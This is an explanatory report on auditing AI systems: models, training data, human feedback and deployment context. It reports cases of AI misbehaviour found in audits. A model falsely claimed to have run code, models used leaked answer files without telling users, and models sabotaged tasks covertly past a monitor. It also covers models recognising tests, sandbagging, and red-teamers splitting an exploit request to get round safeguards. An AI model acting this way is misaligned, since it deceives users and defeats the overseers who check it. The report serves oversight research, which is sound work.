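# Auditing learned systems: models, data, human feedback and deployment context

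## What an audit is, and what makes up a learned system

An AI audit examines an AI system against a stated standard so that people can hold someone to account for the result. The systems discussed here are learned systems, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. They include chatbots, coding assistants, face-recognition tools and the scoring tools that some courts and child-welfare agencies use. An auditor can read the rules of a payroll program, but the auditor of a learned system has to deal with numbers, often billions of them, as well as the data that produced them, the people whose judgements steered the training and the setting in which others use the system. Auditors disagree about which of these an audit should examine, and the question gets harder when the system keeps learning from its users after release.

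### The four elements of an audit

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, aimed at accountability. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) cites an older definition for software from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers: an independent evaluation of whether products and processes conform to applicable regulations, standards and procedures. Under either definition, an audit needs an object, a standard, evidence and an auditor.

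The audit object is the specific thing that the audit examines and that its finding describes. Birhane and colleagues excluded from their survey any study of a prototype that researchers had trained for the purpose, but they accepted studies of stand-ins. For example, the auditors of Proctorio, a commercial exam-monitoring product, tested OpenCV, the open-source software beneath it. A finding about OpenCV applies to Proctorio only if the company changed nothing relevant when building on it, and that assumption needs its own evidence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI agents, ties the object to the configuration in force at run time rather than to the product's name, because a package may load a reduced set of rules under the same name.

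The standard can be as loose as a company's list of AI principles or as precise as the four-fifths rule in American hiring, under which the selection rate for any group should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Without a standard, a measurement can't be used to judge whether a system passes or fails.

The evidence auditors can gather depends on their access. Raji and colleagues note that outside auditors can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs, whereas a company's own auditors can examine the training data and intermediate versions of the model. The quality of evidence also depends on how easily the audited party could have tampered with it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* accounts for this by scoring an audit on three scales, one of them for evidence, and using the lowest score as the grade. An AI agent's own account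 of what it did scores zero on the evidence scale.

Some of the evidence for an audit has to exist before the audit begins. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) uses the term "auditability" for the documents, logs and traceable data that make a systematic check possible. It distinguishes this from explainability, which concerns whether people can follow how a system reaches its decisions. An auditor with good records can check a network against a standard even when nobody can explain its inner workings.

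Everyone asks for independent auditors, but papers disagree on which auditors count as internal. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor internal if it has a contract with the audited organisation, which includes a consultancy that a company hires. Verma and colleagues would call that consultancy external, because they reserve "internal" for the organisation's own audit team. A reader who sees the phrase "external audit" therefore still has to find out who paid for it. Under the protocol just described, AI systems may gather evidence, but a named human with the authority to withhold the audit opinion has to issue it.

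A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that produces a number. Unlike an audit, it doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand what score is good enough for a particular use, and nobody signs the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures a property, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. A benchmark is a form of evaluation. An audit can involve both evaluation and verification, and a qualified party takes responsibility for its conclusion. Auditors often use benchmark scores as evidence, but they must then argue that the scores are relevant to the standard.

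That argument is harder than it looks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap": results on tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Checks on the benchmarks can also go wrong. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied a common check that alters the test items to see whether the score still measures what it should. They ran it on five safety benchmarks with two models and showed that implementation details that do not appear in the reported numbers could create the conclusion. None of their own results passed their six-point test for confirmatory evidence. They call it a small case study, but it is enough to show that an auditor cannot rely on such a check without examining how it was done.

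### Where AI auditing came from

AI auditors took their methods from three older practices: discrimination testing, internal audit and security testing.

Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace the history of discrimination testing. In the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups worked with researchers to document racial discrimination that the law did not yet forbid. In the 1970s, the Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large studies in which real people went looking for a home. Later researchers sent fictitious written applications instead. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each, varied the signals of race, and found that résumés that signaled a Black applicant got markedly fewer callbacks. Auditors of online platforms use much the same design with "sock puppets",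 programs that pose as users and vary one trait at a time. The method is rigorous but narrow, and only 13 of the more than 100 hiring studies covered by one later analysis followed the applicant as far as a job offer.

Internal audit has its roots in finance, aerospace and medical devices. When companies first moved their accounting onto computers in the 1950s, their auditors kept working by hand, "around the computer". In the 1970s, a scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation and a new anti-bribery law pushed companies to build controls into their computer systems, and auditors then had to examine those systems directly. Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, adapted internal audit to AI with a five-stage procedure. Auditors first scope the audit by establishing what the system is for and whom it might harm. They then map who is building it and how it could fail, collect documents,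 run tests, and reflect on the results. The paper's main argument for internal audits is that an inside team can advise the company to drop a product before launch, whereas outside audits tend to come after release, when the system has already harmed people. But Verma and colleagues note that companies rarely share the results of internal audits and that outsiders do not regard these audits as independent.

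The practice of attacking a system to find its flaws came to auditing from security testing. Raji and colleagues liken algorithm audits to bug bounties, in which companies pay outside hackers to find flaws in released software. Security testers, who look for a single input that breaks a system, and discrimination testers, who look for a difference between group averages, now both call their work auditing.

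Vecchione and colleagues complain that almost any empirical study of an algorithm may be called an audit. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, and most of the audits among them examined a product, a model or an algorithm. Fewer examined datasets or what they call ecosystems, meaning the communities and institutions around a system. The word "accountability" appeared in 14% of the abstracts on products and models, 9% of those on data and a third of those on ecosystems. Counting words in abstracts is a crude measure, and there were only 15 ecosystem abstracts. But Birhane and colleagues also looked for consequences and found that only some audits led to any. One audit led the makers of the image collection 80 Million Tiny Images to withdraw it.

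### How a learned system comes to behave as it does

The model is the trained network. Numbers pass through layers of connected units, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. A checkpoint is a saved version of all the weights.

Developers first collect a vast amount of training data, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and some harmful material. In pre-training, the network processes this text and adjusts its weights to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting base model has learned a lot but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, received the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush,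 then the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3, which had gone through further training, gave the name and the dates of office in two sentences and stopped.

Part of that further training is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue the training on a much smaller set of instructions with good answers. Human feedback, in the form of people's ratings, choices or reactions, does the next part of the work. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, then trains on these choices until it can predict them. It gives every answer a score *r*, and in the standard formulation, known as Bradley–Terry, the scores are tied to the choices by

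P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either one, and a wider gap makes the higher-scoring answer more likely to be preferred. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that this turns a qualitative judgement into a single number that an algorithm can increase. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

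The reward signal is therefore a prediction of how particular people would choose between particular answers. Lambert calls it at best a proxy, and optimizing for it too heavily can raise the score without improving the answers. For mathematics and code, developers can replace the raters with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. These later stages of training matter a good deal even when the base model hardly changes. Lambert reports that OLMoE, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, went from 35 to 48 on an average of popular benchmarks after its makers revised only the later training.

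A learned system also includes its deployment context: the instructions, memory, tools, filters and interface around the model, the users, and the institution that acts on the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines models with a chat window, web access and other parts. Context can change behaviour drastically. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the platform X. By the company's own account, reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the cause was an outdated line in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), not the language model itself. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) adds that xAI traced the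 problem to a code update on the night of 7 July and published the new prompt.

A single setting can cause a dispute. Vecchione and colleagues describe how the ACLU, a civil liberties group, found that Amazon's face-recognition product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, when Amazon recommended 99% for public safety work. The ACLU replied that real users would probably use the default too. Both sides accepted what the software did at each setting but disagreed about which setting counted as the product.

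A compact notation holds all of this together:

```
weights = Train(data, feedback)
output  = Model(weights, context, user input)

where there is a feedback loop:
next data, next feedback  depend on  past outputs
```

This notation shows where a change can enter the system, but it is a simplification. *Train* hides the choice of algorithm and the order of the stages. The same inputs to *Model* can give different outputs, since most systems pick their words partly at random. Some of the context, such as a filter on answers or a judge who reads a risk score, also acts after the network has produced its output.

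### Three ways a released system can change

In the simplest case, the weights stay fixed and only the *context* and *user input* change. Between March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained that its quality was falling. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the cause was three changes to the product around the model, which left the weights unaffected. One was an instruction in the system prompt to be less wordy. Anthropic added it on 16 April and removed it on 20 April because, together with other prompt changes, it had made the code worse. The company's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. Strictly speaking, this was not learning after release, which means a lasting change in behaviour caused by use, because engineers caused the change.

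A system whose *weights* stay fixed can still learn if it keeps a memory, because past outputs and conversations become part of its next *context*. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent work through software problems for three rounds and store the strategies it distilled. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before this, but only 54.4% with the stored strategies in its context. The rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, a smaller change than the fall in refusals, presumably because an agent that fails to refuse may also fail to produce anything harmful. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) provides evidence against harmful content in memory as a general explanation for such declines. Every stored experience in that study came from a harmless task, yet attacks succeeded more often within the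 early steps, and no model returned to its initial level of safety.

Stored notes about the user can also affect a model's behaviour. *PersistBench* (2026) compares five models with and without such notes. Without them, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) fell substantially in every model, to an average failure rate of about 30%. Some of the remaining failures may be measurement errors, because the AI judge was given the notes in both conditions and could mistake chance agreement for sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar tendency when models are given users' earlier conversations, though all of those conversations were with one model.

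In the remaining case, use changes the weights. Past outputs and people's reactions to them become the next *data* and *feedback*, and the developer runs *Train* again. This changes *weights* even if *context* stays the same. The code editor Cursor does this with live users, and user ratings also fed into the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered people. The loop can also run without users. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on tasks they generated themselves and found that all of them had become less safe. In two models tracked over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually.

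Many products mix these cases. Shao and colleagues describe an agent as a model, a memory, a set of tools and a workflow, any of which may change after a task. In the notation, the model is *weights*, and the memory, tools and workflow belong to *context*.

### Five candidate objects and three disputes

There are serious advocates for auditing each of five things. Some would audit the model, because every product that uses the same weights inherits their abilities and faults. Others would audit the training data and human feedback, because the weights are hard to read and many of their faults began in the data and feedback. A third group would examine the deployed system together with its users, arguing that this is where harm happens. Brundage and colleagues would audit the developer, because risk also depends on a company's security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions.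 A fifth option is to audit the rules by which a system changes, because they may outlast any particular version of it. Practice focuses heavily on the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which more than 57% of responsible AI measures target the model and only 3% target the full system.

Advocates of auditing disagree on three questions. The first is whether checking the model, the data and the filters separately amounts to checking the system. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging the whole by one part. The second is how long a finding stays true, since they estimate that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. The third, which may be the hardest, is whom to compare users with. To learn whether a system has changed its users, an auditor needs some record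 of people it has not changed, and such people are difficult to find once nearly everyone uses the system.

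## The case for auditing the model itself

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two products that run on the same network weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report of test results released with them in September. Fable is available to everyone and has filters that block dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser filters and is available only to vetted people and organisations. The same weights also power Claude Security, which scans code for flaws. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the version that followed in November. An auditor who examined each product separately would repeat much of the work, and would have to start again whenever a customer built something new on the model.

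Advocates of model audits have other reasons besides saving effort. A saved set of weights does not change, so a second auditor can repeat the first one's tests on exactly the same object, which is impossible with a crowd of users or a system prompt that engineers keep editing. Anyone who steals the weights also gets all the model's dangerous abilities, without the filters. Most ambitiously, advocates argue that if a model cannot help design a new pathogen even with its filters off, whatever the prompt or tools, then no product built on it can either, and nobody needs to check the products for that ability.

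Leading developers already organise their testing around the model. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, describes two stages. The developer first tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and tests whether they work.

### Fixing the version and drawing out its ability

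Developers save many checkpoints of a model, which Anthropic calls snapshots, so an auditor first has to decide which one the finding will describe. Anthropic ran most of its tests on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. For much of the biology work it used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version without the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. Refusals hide ability, since a model that refuses to answer a question about viruses gets the same score as one that can't. But Anthropic suspects that some weaknesses its reviewers saw were worse in the helpful-only version than in the released one, which would mean the released model is somewhat more capable than the tests suggested. It says this modestly lowers its confidence.

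The next step is capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. In one of Anthropic's tests, made with Dyno Therapeutics, the model had to design new RNA sequences that score highly on an undisclosed laboratory measurement. It got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, and made eight attempts. It beat the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants on design and the 90th on prediction. Anthropic then gave it 24 hours, twice the tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, and it improved on every measure. In a cybersecurity test called ExploitBench, the model had to attack known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It captured an average of 11.80 of 16 progress markers, and 12.61 when the software prompted it to keep trying each time it stopped early.

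These results also raise the objection that a model has no fixed ability to audit if tools and instructions change what it can do. The effect can be large and hard to predict. In LinuxArena, a model does ordinary work on a real Linux machine while secretly attempting a harmful side task, and a second model watches for sabotage. Anthropic ran an automated search for the prompts that produced the most undetected sabotage, which markedly raised the success rate of every model except one. Mythos 5.1 reached about 22% with extended reasoning off but only 13.9% with it on, so a tester who assumed that more reasoning always brings out more ability would have reported the lower number.

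Other models can supply missing abilities too. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, sent the model more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours and never got a working exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions, the testers got a working exploit by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could have done as much without Fable's help.

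Advocates of model audits reply that testers should use tools at least as strong as an attacker's and then leave a safety margin. Anthropic leaves one by treating Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon, although it finds this hard to establish. It has also widened the biology safeguards beyond what its own thresholds required, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports the same precaution for that model.

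A margin makes sense when each model is a little better than the last, but nobody knows how to calculate how wide it should be. One successful run proves that a model has an ability, but to show that it lacks one, an auditor has to generalise from the tested prompts and tools to all others, including those not yet invented. Anthropic concedes that drawing out a model's full scientific usefulness is "challenging and error-prone", even for experts. The argument from missing abilities is therefore valid, but its premise is very hard to establish for a model near a threshold, so the argument works best for models that fall far short of it.

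### Testing what the model tends to do

A model that could sabotage a computer may never try to, so Anthropic studies what models tend to do through what it calls an automated behavioural audit. An investigator model works through about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten, and can invent users, supply tools and restart conversations. Anthropic ran about 4,100 of these sessions for each model. A judge model then scored every transcript on several dozen traits, such as deceiving users or bypassing an approval step. Overall, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. The scores depend on the choice of scenarios, so Anthropic uses them mainly to compare models. The investigators and the judge were also Claude models, so they could miss a fault they share with the model being tested.

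Behaviour depends on context even more visibly than ability does. When Anthropic tested the model with harmful requests in seven languages, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them without a system prompt and to 99.53% in the Claude app, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. The failure rate fell by a factor of about eleven, although the weights were the same. An advocate of model audits can answer that the result without a system prompt matters more to outside developers, who write their own system prompts and may omit safety instructions.

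There is also a limit that no choice of scenario removes. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each session, and the sessions are independent, the chance that an audit of *n* sessions sees nothing is

P(no failure seen) = (1 − p)^n

An audit of 4,100 sessions has about a 66% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions. In a product with a million sessions a day, that failure would happen about a hundred times daily. A model that wanted to escape detection could in principle misbehave this rarely on purpose. Anthropic tested for this ability by asking models to take a harmless action 1% of the time. Unless the prompt supplied a source of randomness or a working procedure, Mythos 5.1 never took the action in 4,000 samples, and neither did the other models. This makes deliberately rare misbehavior unlikely for now, but accidental failures that are this rare are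 still just as hard to catch.

### Examining the internals

Auditors have long wanted to look inside the network as well. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss too much. With access to the weights and activations (the numbers that pass between the network's layers), an auditor can search for attacks more efficiently, retrain the model to expose hidden abilities and look for the mechanism behind a fault. They also wanted auditors to see documents about how the developer built and tested the model. Brundage and colleagues also recommend access to model internals, with more access for audits meant to give more assurance.

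Anthropic's main tool for this is a natural language autoencoder, a network that turns the activations at a word into an English description. An investigator model compares these descriptions with what the audited model wrote. In one coding conversation, Mythos 5.1 wrote that the second version of its program "wins decisively" in its runs, although it could not run code. The descriptions at those words included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". An auditor with only the transcript could have shown that the statement was false. The descriptions add evidence that the model represented it as false while writing it, which matters if the standard forbids deception rather than error.

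This evidence needs careful handling because the autoencoder is itself a trained network and can describe an activation wrongly. The transcripts had also already been flagged as concerning, so they can't be used to estimate how common a fault is. All the activations came from an early snapshot rather than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic found nothing in this analysis that it considered a sign of significant misalignment.

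### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested than it does in real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites studies from 2025 which found that models can often distinguish the two, and that larger models do so better. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between testing and real use in every model it examined. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a passage in which Anthropic declined to publish the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model's output so often identified the scenarios as tests. An outside evaluator later declined to give a verdict on another model's alignment for the same reason.

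Counting such remarks is not enough, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 did this at least some of the time. cheema's essay *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) discusses the company's newer figures, which come from internal readouts. In 43% of the behavioural audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2, a judge model connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2. The share was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic did not estimate how much awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour or in which direction, and cheema argues that readers therefore can't tell how far to discount the audit.

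A model that suspects it is being tested can bias an audit in either direction. If it behaves better than usual, the audit is too favourable. But Anthropic's readouts from Mythos 5.1 also included cases in which the model thought the setting was fake, suspected a test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. If it would have refused a real request, the audit made it look worse than it is.

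Evidence is mixed on how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study in which reasoning models' saying that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests that this may not hold for newer models. It gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The experiment also told the models about the test, which is different from letting them work it out. Even so, the two models came out only about two months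 apart, and an auditor could not safely have assumed that the second would react like the first.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic starts some scenarios from real internal sessions and gives the model copies of the company's own code. It uses real sessions sparingly, because a session that one model produced looks unnatural when another has to continue it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily models recognise a given benchmark as a test, so that auditors can replace the most obvious ones. The other remedy is to intervene in the model's internals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its activations, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. This is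 good evidence that the method can work, although the researchers knew which behaviour they had trained into the model, and an auditor of a commercial model would not have that knowledge.

Tests of ability suffer less from this problem than tests of behaviour. A model that recognises a test can deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, but it can score above its true ability only by cheating. Anthropic's grader checked 800 transcripts from biology and cybersecurity tests for sandbagging and rated none above 1 out of 10. Cheating is a more practical worry. In coding tasks where the files contained the answer, Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user 70.1% of the time.

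### From test results to a claim about risk

In the last step, the auditor judges how dangerous the model is, and the scores only partly determine that judgment. Anthropic's lower biological threshold concerns help with known weapons. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On questions about virology images it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. But it met all the criteria for designing DNA that evades safety screening for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic concluded that the model may cross the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that outside assessors rerun tests whose results fall close to a threshold, and the task on which the model scored 0.81 is an obvious candidate.

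A model crosses the higher threshold if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon. Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's marks for notable capability on the relevant automated tests, but Anthropic concluded from the judgments of people who worked with the model that it falls short. Biologists gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and reviewers found that it rarely had new ideas and reassured users about real obstacles until someone challenged it. These reasons are sensible, but outsiders still can't tell what result would have changed the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same complaint about the next version in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the threshold but asks what number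 would have crossed it.

Outside testing of Mythos 5.1 was narrower. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of access to study whether the model could automate AI research. It ran three tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. It concluded that the model probably could not "fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, so its work can serve as evidence in an audit but is not itself an audit opinion.

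Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses the risk that a model itself acts against its developer's wishes with a chain of eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and the listed limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Mythos 5.1 made the first claim harder to defend, because it did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well on LinuxArena as the previous best model. Anthropic replied that it had also improved the monitor that watches its models at work. The older model had reached 15% against the old monitor, which is between Mythos 5.1's two results against the new one. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk at "low", and METR agreed in its October 2026 review, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but it depends on the company's monitor as well as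 on the weights, so it does not cover a stolen copy of the model, which would run without that monitor.

### Why the law attaches duties to models

Lawmakers have practical reasons to regulate models, since a few companies train the most capable ones and thousands of others build on them without being able to see how they work. The European Union's AI Act therefore gives providers of general-purpose models their own duties, separate from the rules for finished systems. Providers must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on their models the information they need, and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

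The Act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Regulators can apply this threshold before any product exists, though it measures the amount of computation rather than the model's abilities. These providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, explains in more detail how to meet these duties. Its signatories undertake to elicit abilities at least as well as a likely misuser could, to test with the tools the model will have in use, to guard against sandbagging and to leave a safety margin. In most cases they must also bring in independent outside evaluators. Anthropic's compliance framework covers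 both this code and California's law on frontier models.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties also cover training data, because every provider, even of a free open-source model, must publish a summary of the content it used to train the model.

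## The case for auditing training data and human feedback

In November 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch. The word became even more common in later models, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the cause. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI then compared answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy style scored the answers that mentioned them higher. The habit had also spread to answers written without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks this happened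 partly because it reused the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit.

Someone who audited only the model could have counted how often it mentioned goblins but would have had to guess why. The obvious fix would have been to instruct the model to stop. OpenAI did add such an instruction for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. For later training, it removed the reward signal and filtered the data.

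People who favour auditing data and feedback cite cases like this. A model's behaviour is caused partly by its training data and by what its training rewarded, and an auditor who knows the causes knows where else to look for problems. The data also exist before the model does, so an auditor can catch a fault before anyone pays to train a model on it. People can also read training examples, unlike a model's billions of weights.

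The goblins were an easy case, though. Users and staff had already noticed the habit, so OpenAI knew what to look for, and a plain text search could find it.

### What a data audit examines

In a data audit, the auditor first checks where each example came from, how the developer obtained it, and whether a person or another model wrote it. The auditor then looks for errors, duplicates and harmful material, and checks how well the data represent different groups of people. If examples have labels, such as "good hire" or "toxic", the auditor also asks who assigned them and under what instructions.

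In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues suggest that the law could make developers disclose the origin and balance of their data and justify how they acquired and cleaned it. They prefer disclosure to fixed limits because developers can usually get around such limits. Disclosure also stays useful when people change their minds about what is acceptable, and someone who contests an AI's decision could cite badly cleaned data as a reason. The EU's AI Act takes a modest step in this direction by requiring a public summary of training content.

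But Cen and colleagues do not think training data can show whether a system meets a standard. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a hiring tool discriminates by race. Developers can build both a discriminatory tool and a fair one from the same dataset, depending on how they use it, so the auditor can at best work out which tools are likely. Cen and colleagues would therefore start with the trained model and add limited access to the data. This is a strong objection to auditing data alone, but it does not count against using data to explain a fault once someone has found it, which the goblins show can be useful.

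### What a feedback audit examines

Human feedback usually reaches a developer as preference pairs, each with a rater's choice. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, describe such a dataset as the product of three steps:

```
P(prompt) × P(answer A, answer B | prompt) × P(choice | prompt, A, B)
```

An auditor can examine each step. The prompts determine which subjects the feedback covers, and the choices depend on the raters and their instructions. The pairs of answers are easy to overlook, but a model can learn a preference from the dataset only where the two answers differ. If both answers always express secular values, or both always express traditional ones, the choices can't show which values the raters prefer.

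The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets both asked people to start conversations about values, with the same instruction. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model that was told to write four answers with diverse values, and they differ in content, such as whether they mention social justice. An auditor could find this difference before the developer pays any raters.

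To find out what raters reward, Movva and colleagues first turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such numbers down into a few separate features, then learns 32 ways in which the answers in a dataset tend to differ. On average, about four of them apply to a given pair. Next, a language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, and a second model checks the description on 300 other pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how each feature *z* affects the choice when the difference in length *ℓ* is held constant:

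```
P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)
```

Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and a large *β* means that the feature is associated with being chosen, or with being rejected if *β* is negative. Unlike checks for known problems, such as a preference for long answers, the method doesn't need a list of suspected problems in advance. When predicting choices, it achieves about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. Some raters also wrote down their reasons, and 60.4% of those reasons matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

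Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets and found that they often pull in opposite directions. Some of the effects are large:

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in its chance of winning, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
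| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 |

LMArena is a website where visitors compare the answers of two models and vote. Its voters tend to vote against refusals even when the request is toxic and the other answer is unsafe, while the raters of HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, prefer the refusal. Developers often mix such datasets, which makes the training signal contradictory. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found a milder disagreement among three preference datasets. Two of them reward politeness, but the third, which consists of votes from LMArena-style comparisons, hardly does.

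Movva and colleagues then tested whether the refusal votes make a reward model less safe. A reward model they trained on the LMArena votes scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. After they swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest, a new reward model scored 46.2%, with no measurable loss on mathematics or following instructions. This is the best evidence here that a feedback audit can find a cause, since they changed only the suspect labels. However, 46.2% is still a poor score, and they tested only the reward model, not a chatbot trained with it.

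The sustainability result shows that a table of preferences can be misleading. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found answers that brought up sustainability where it had nothing to do with the question. The raters of Community Alignment were probably objecting to this irrelevance rather than to environmentalism, since three-quarters of them place themselves at the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to mark down the subject everywhere, including where it is relevant.

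Averages hide disagreement among raters too. Community Alignment records who gave each rating. Its raters as a group strongly prefer bullet points to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% prefer paragraphs. An auditor can find such a minority only if the developer recorded which ratings came from the same rater. Developers who collect feedback from live users, as OpenAI did with the thumbs-up ratings used in the withdrawn GPT-4o update, also need to know which users respond.

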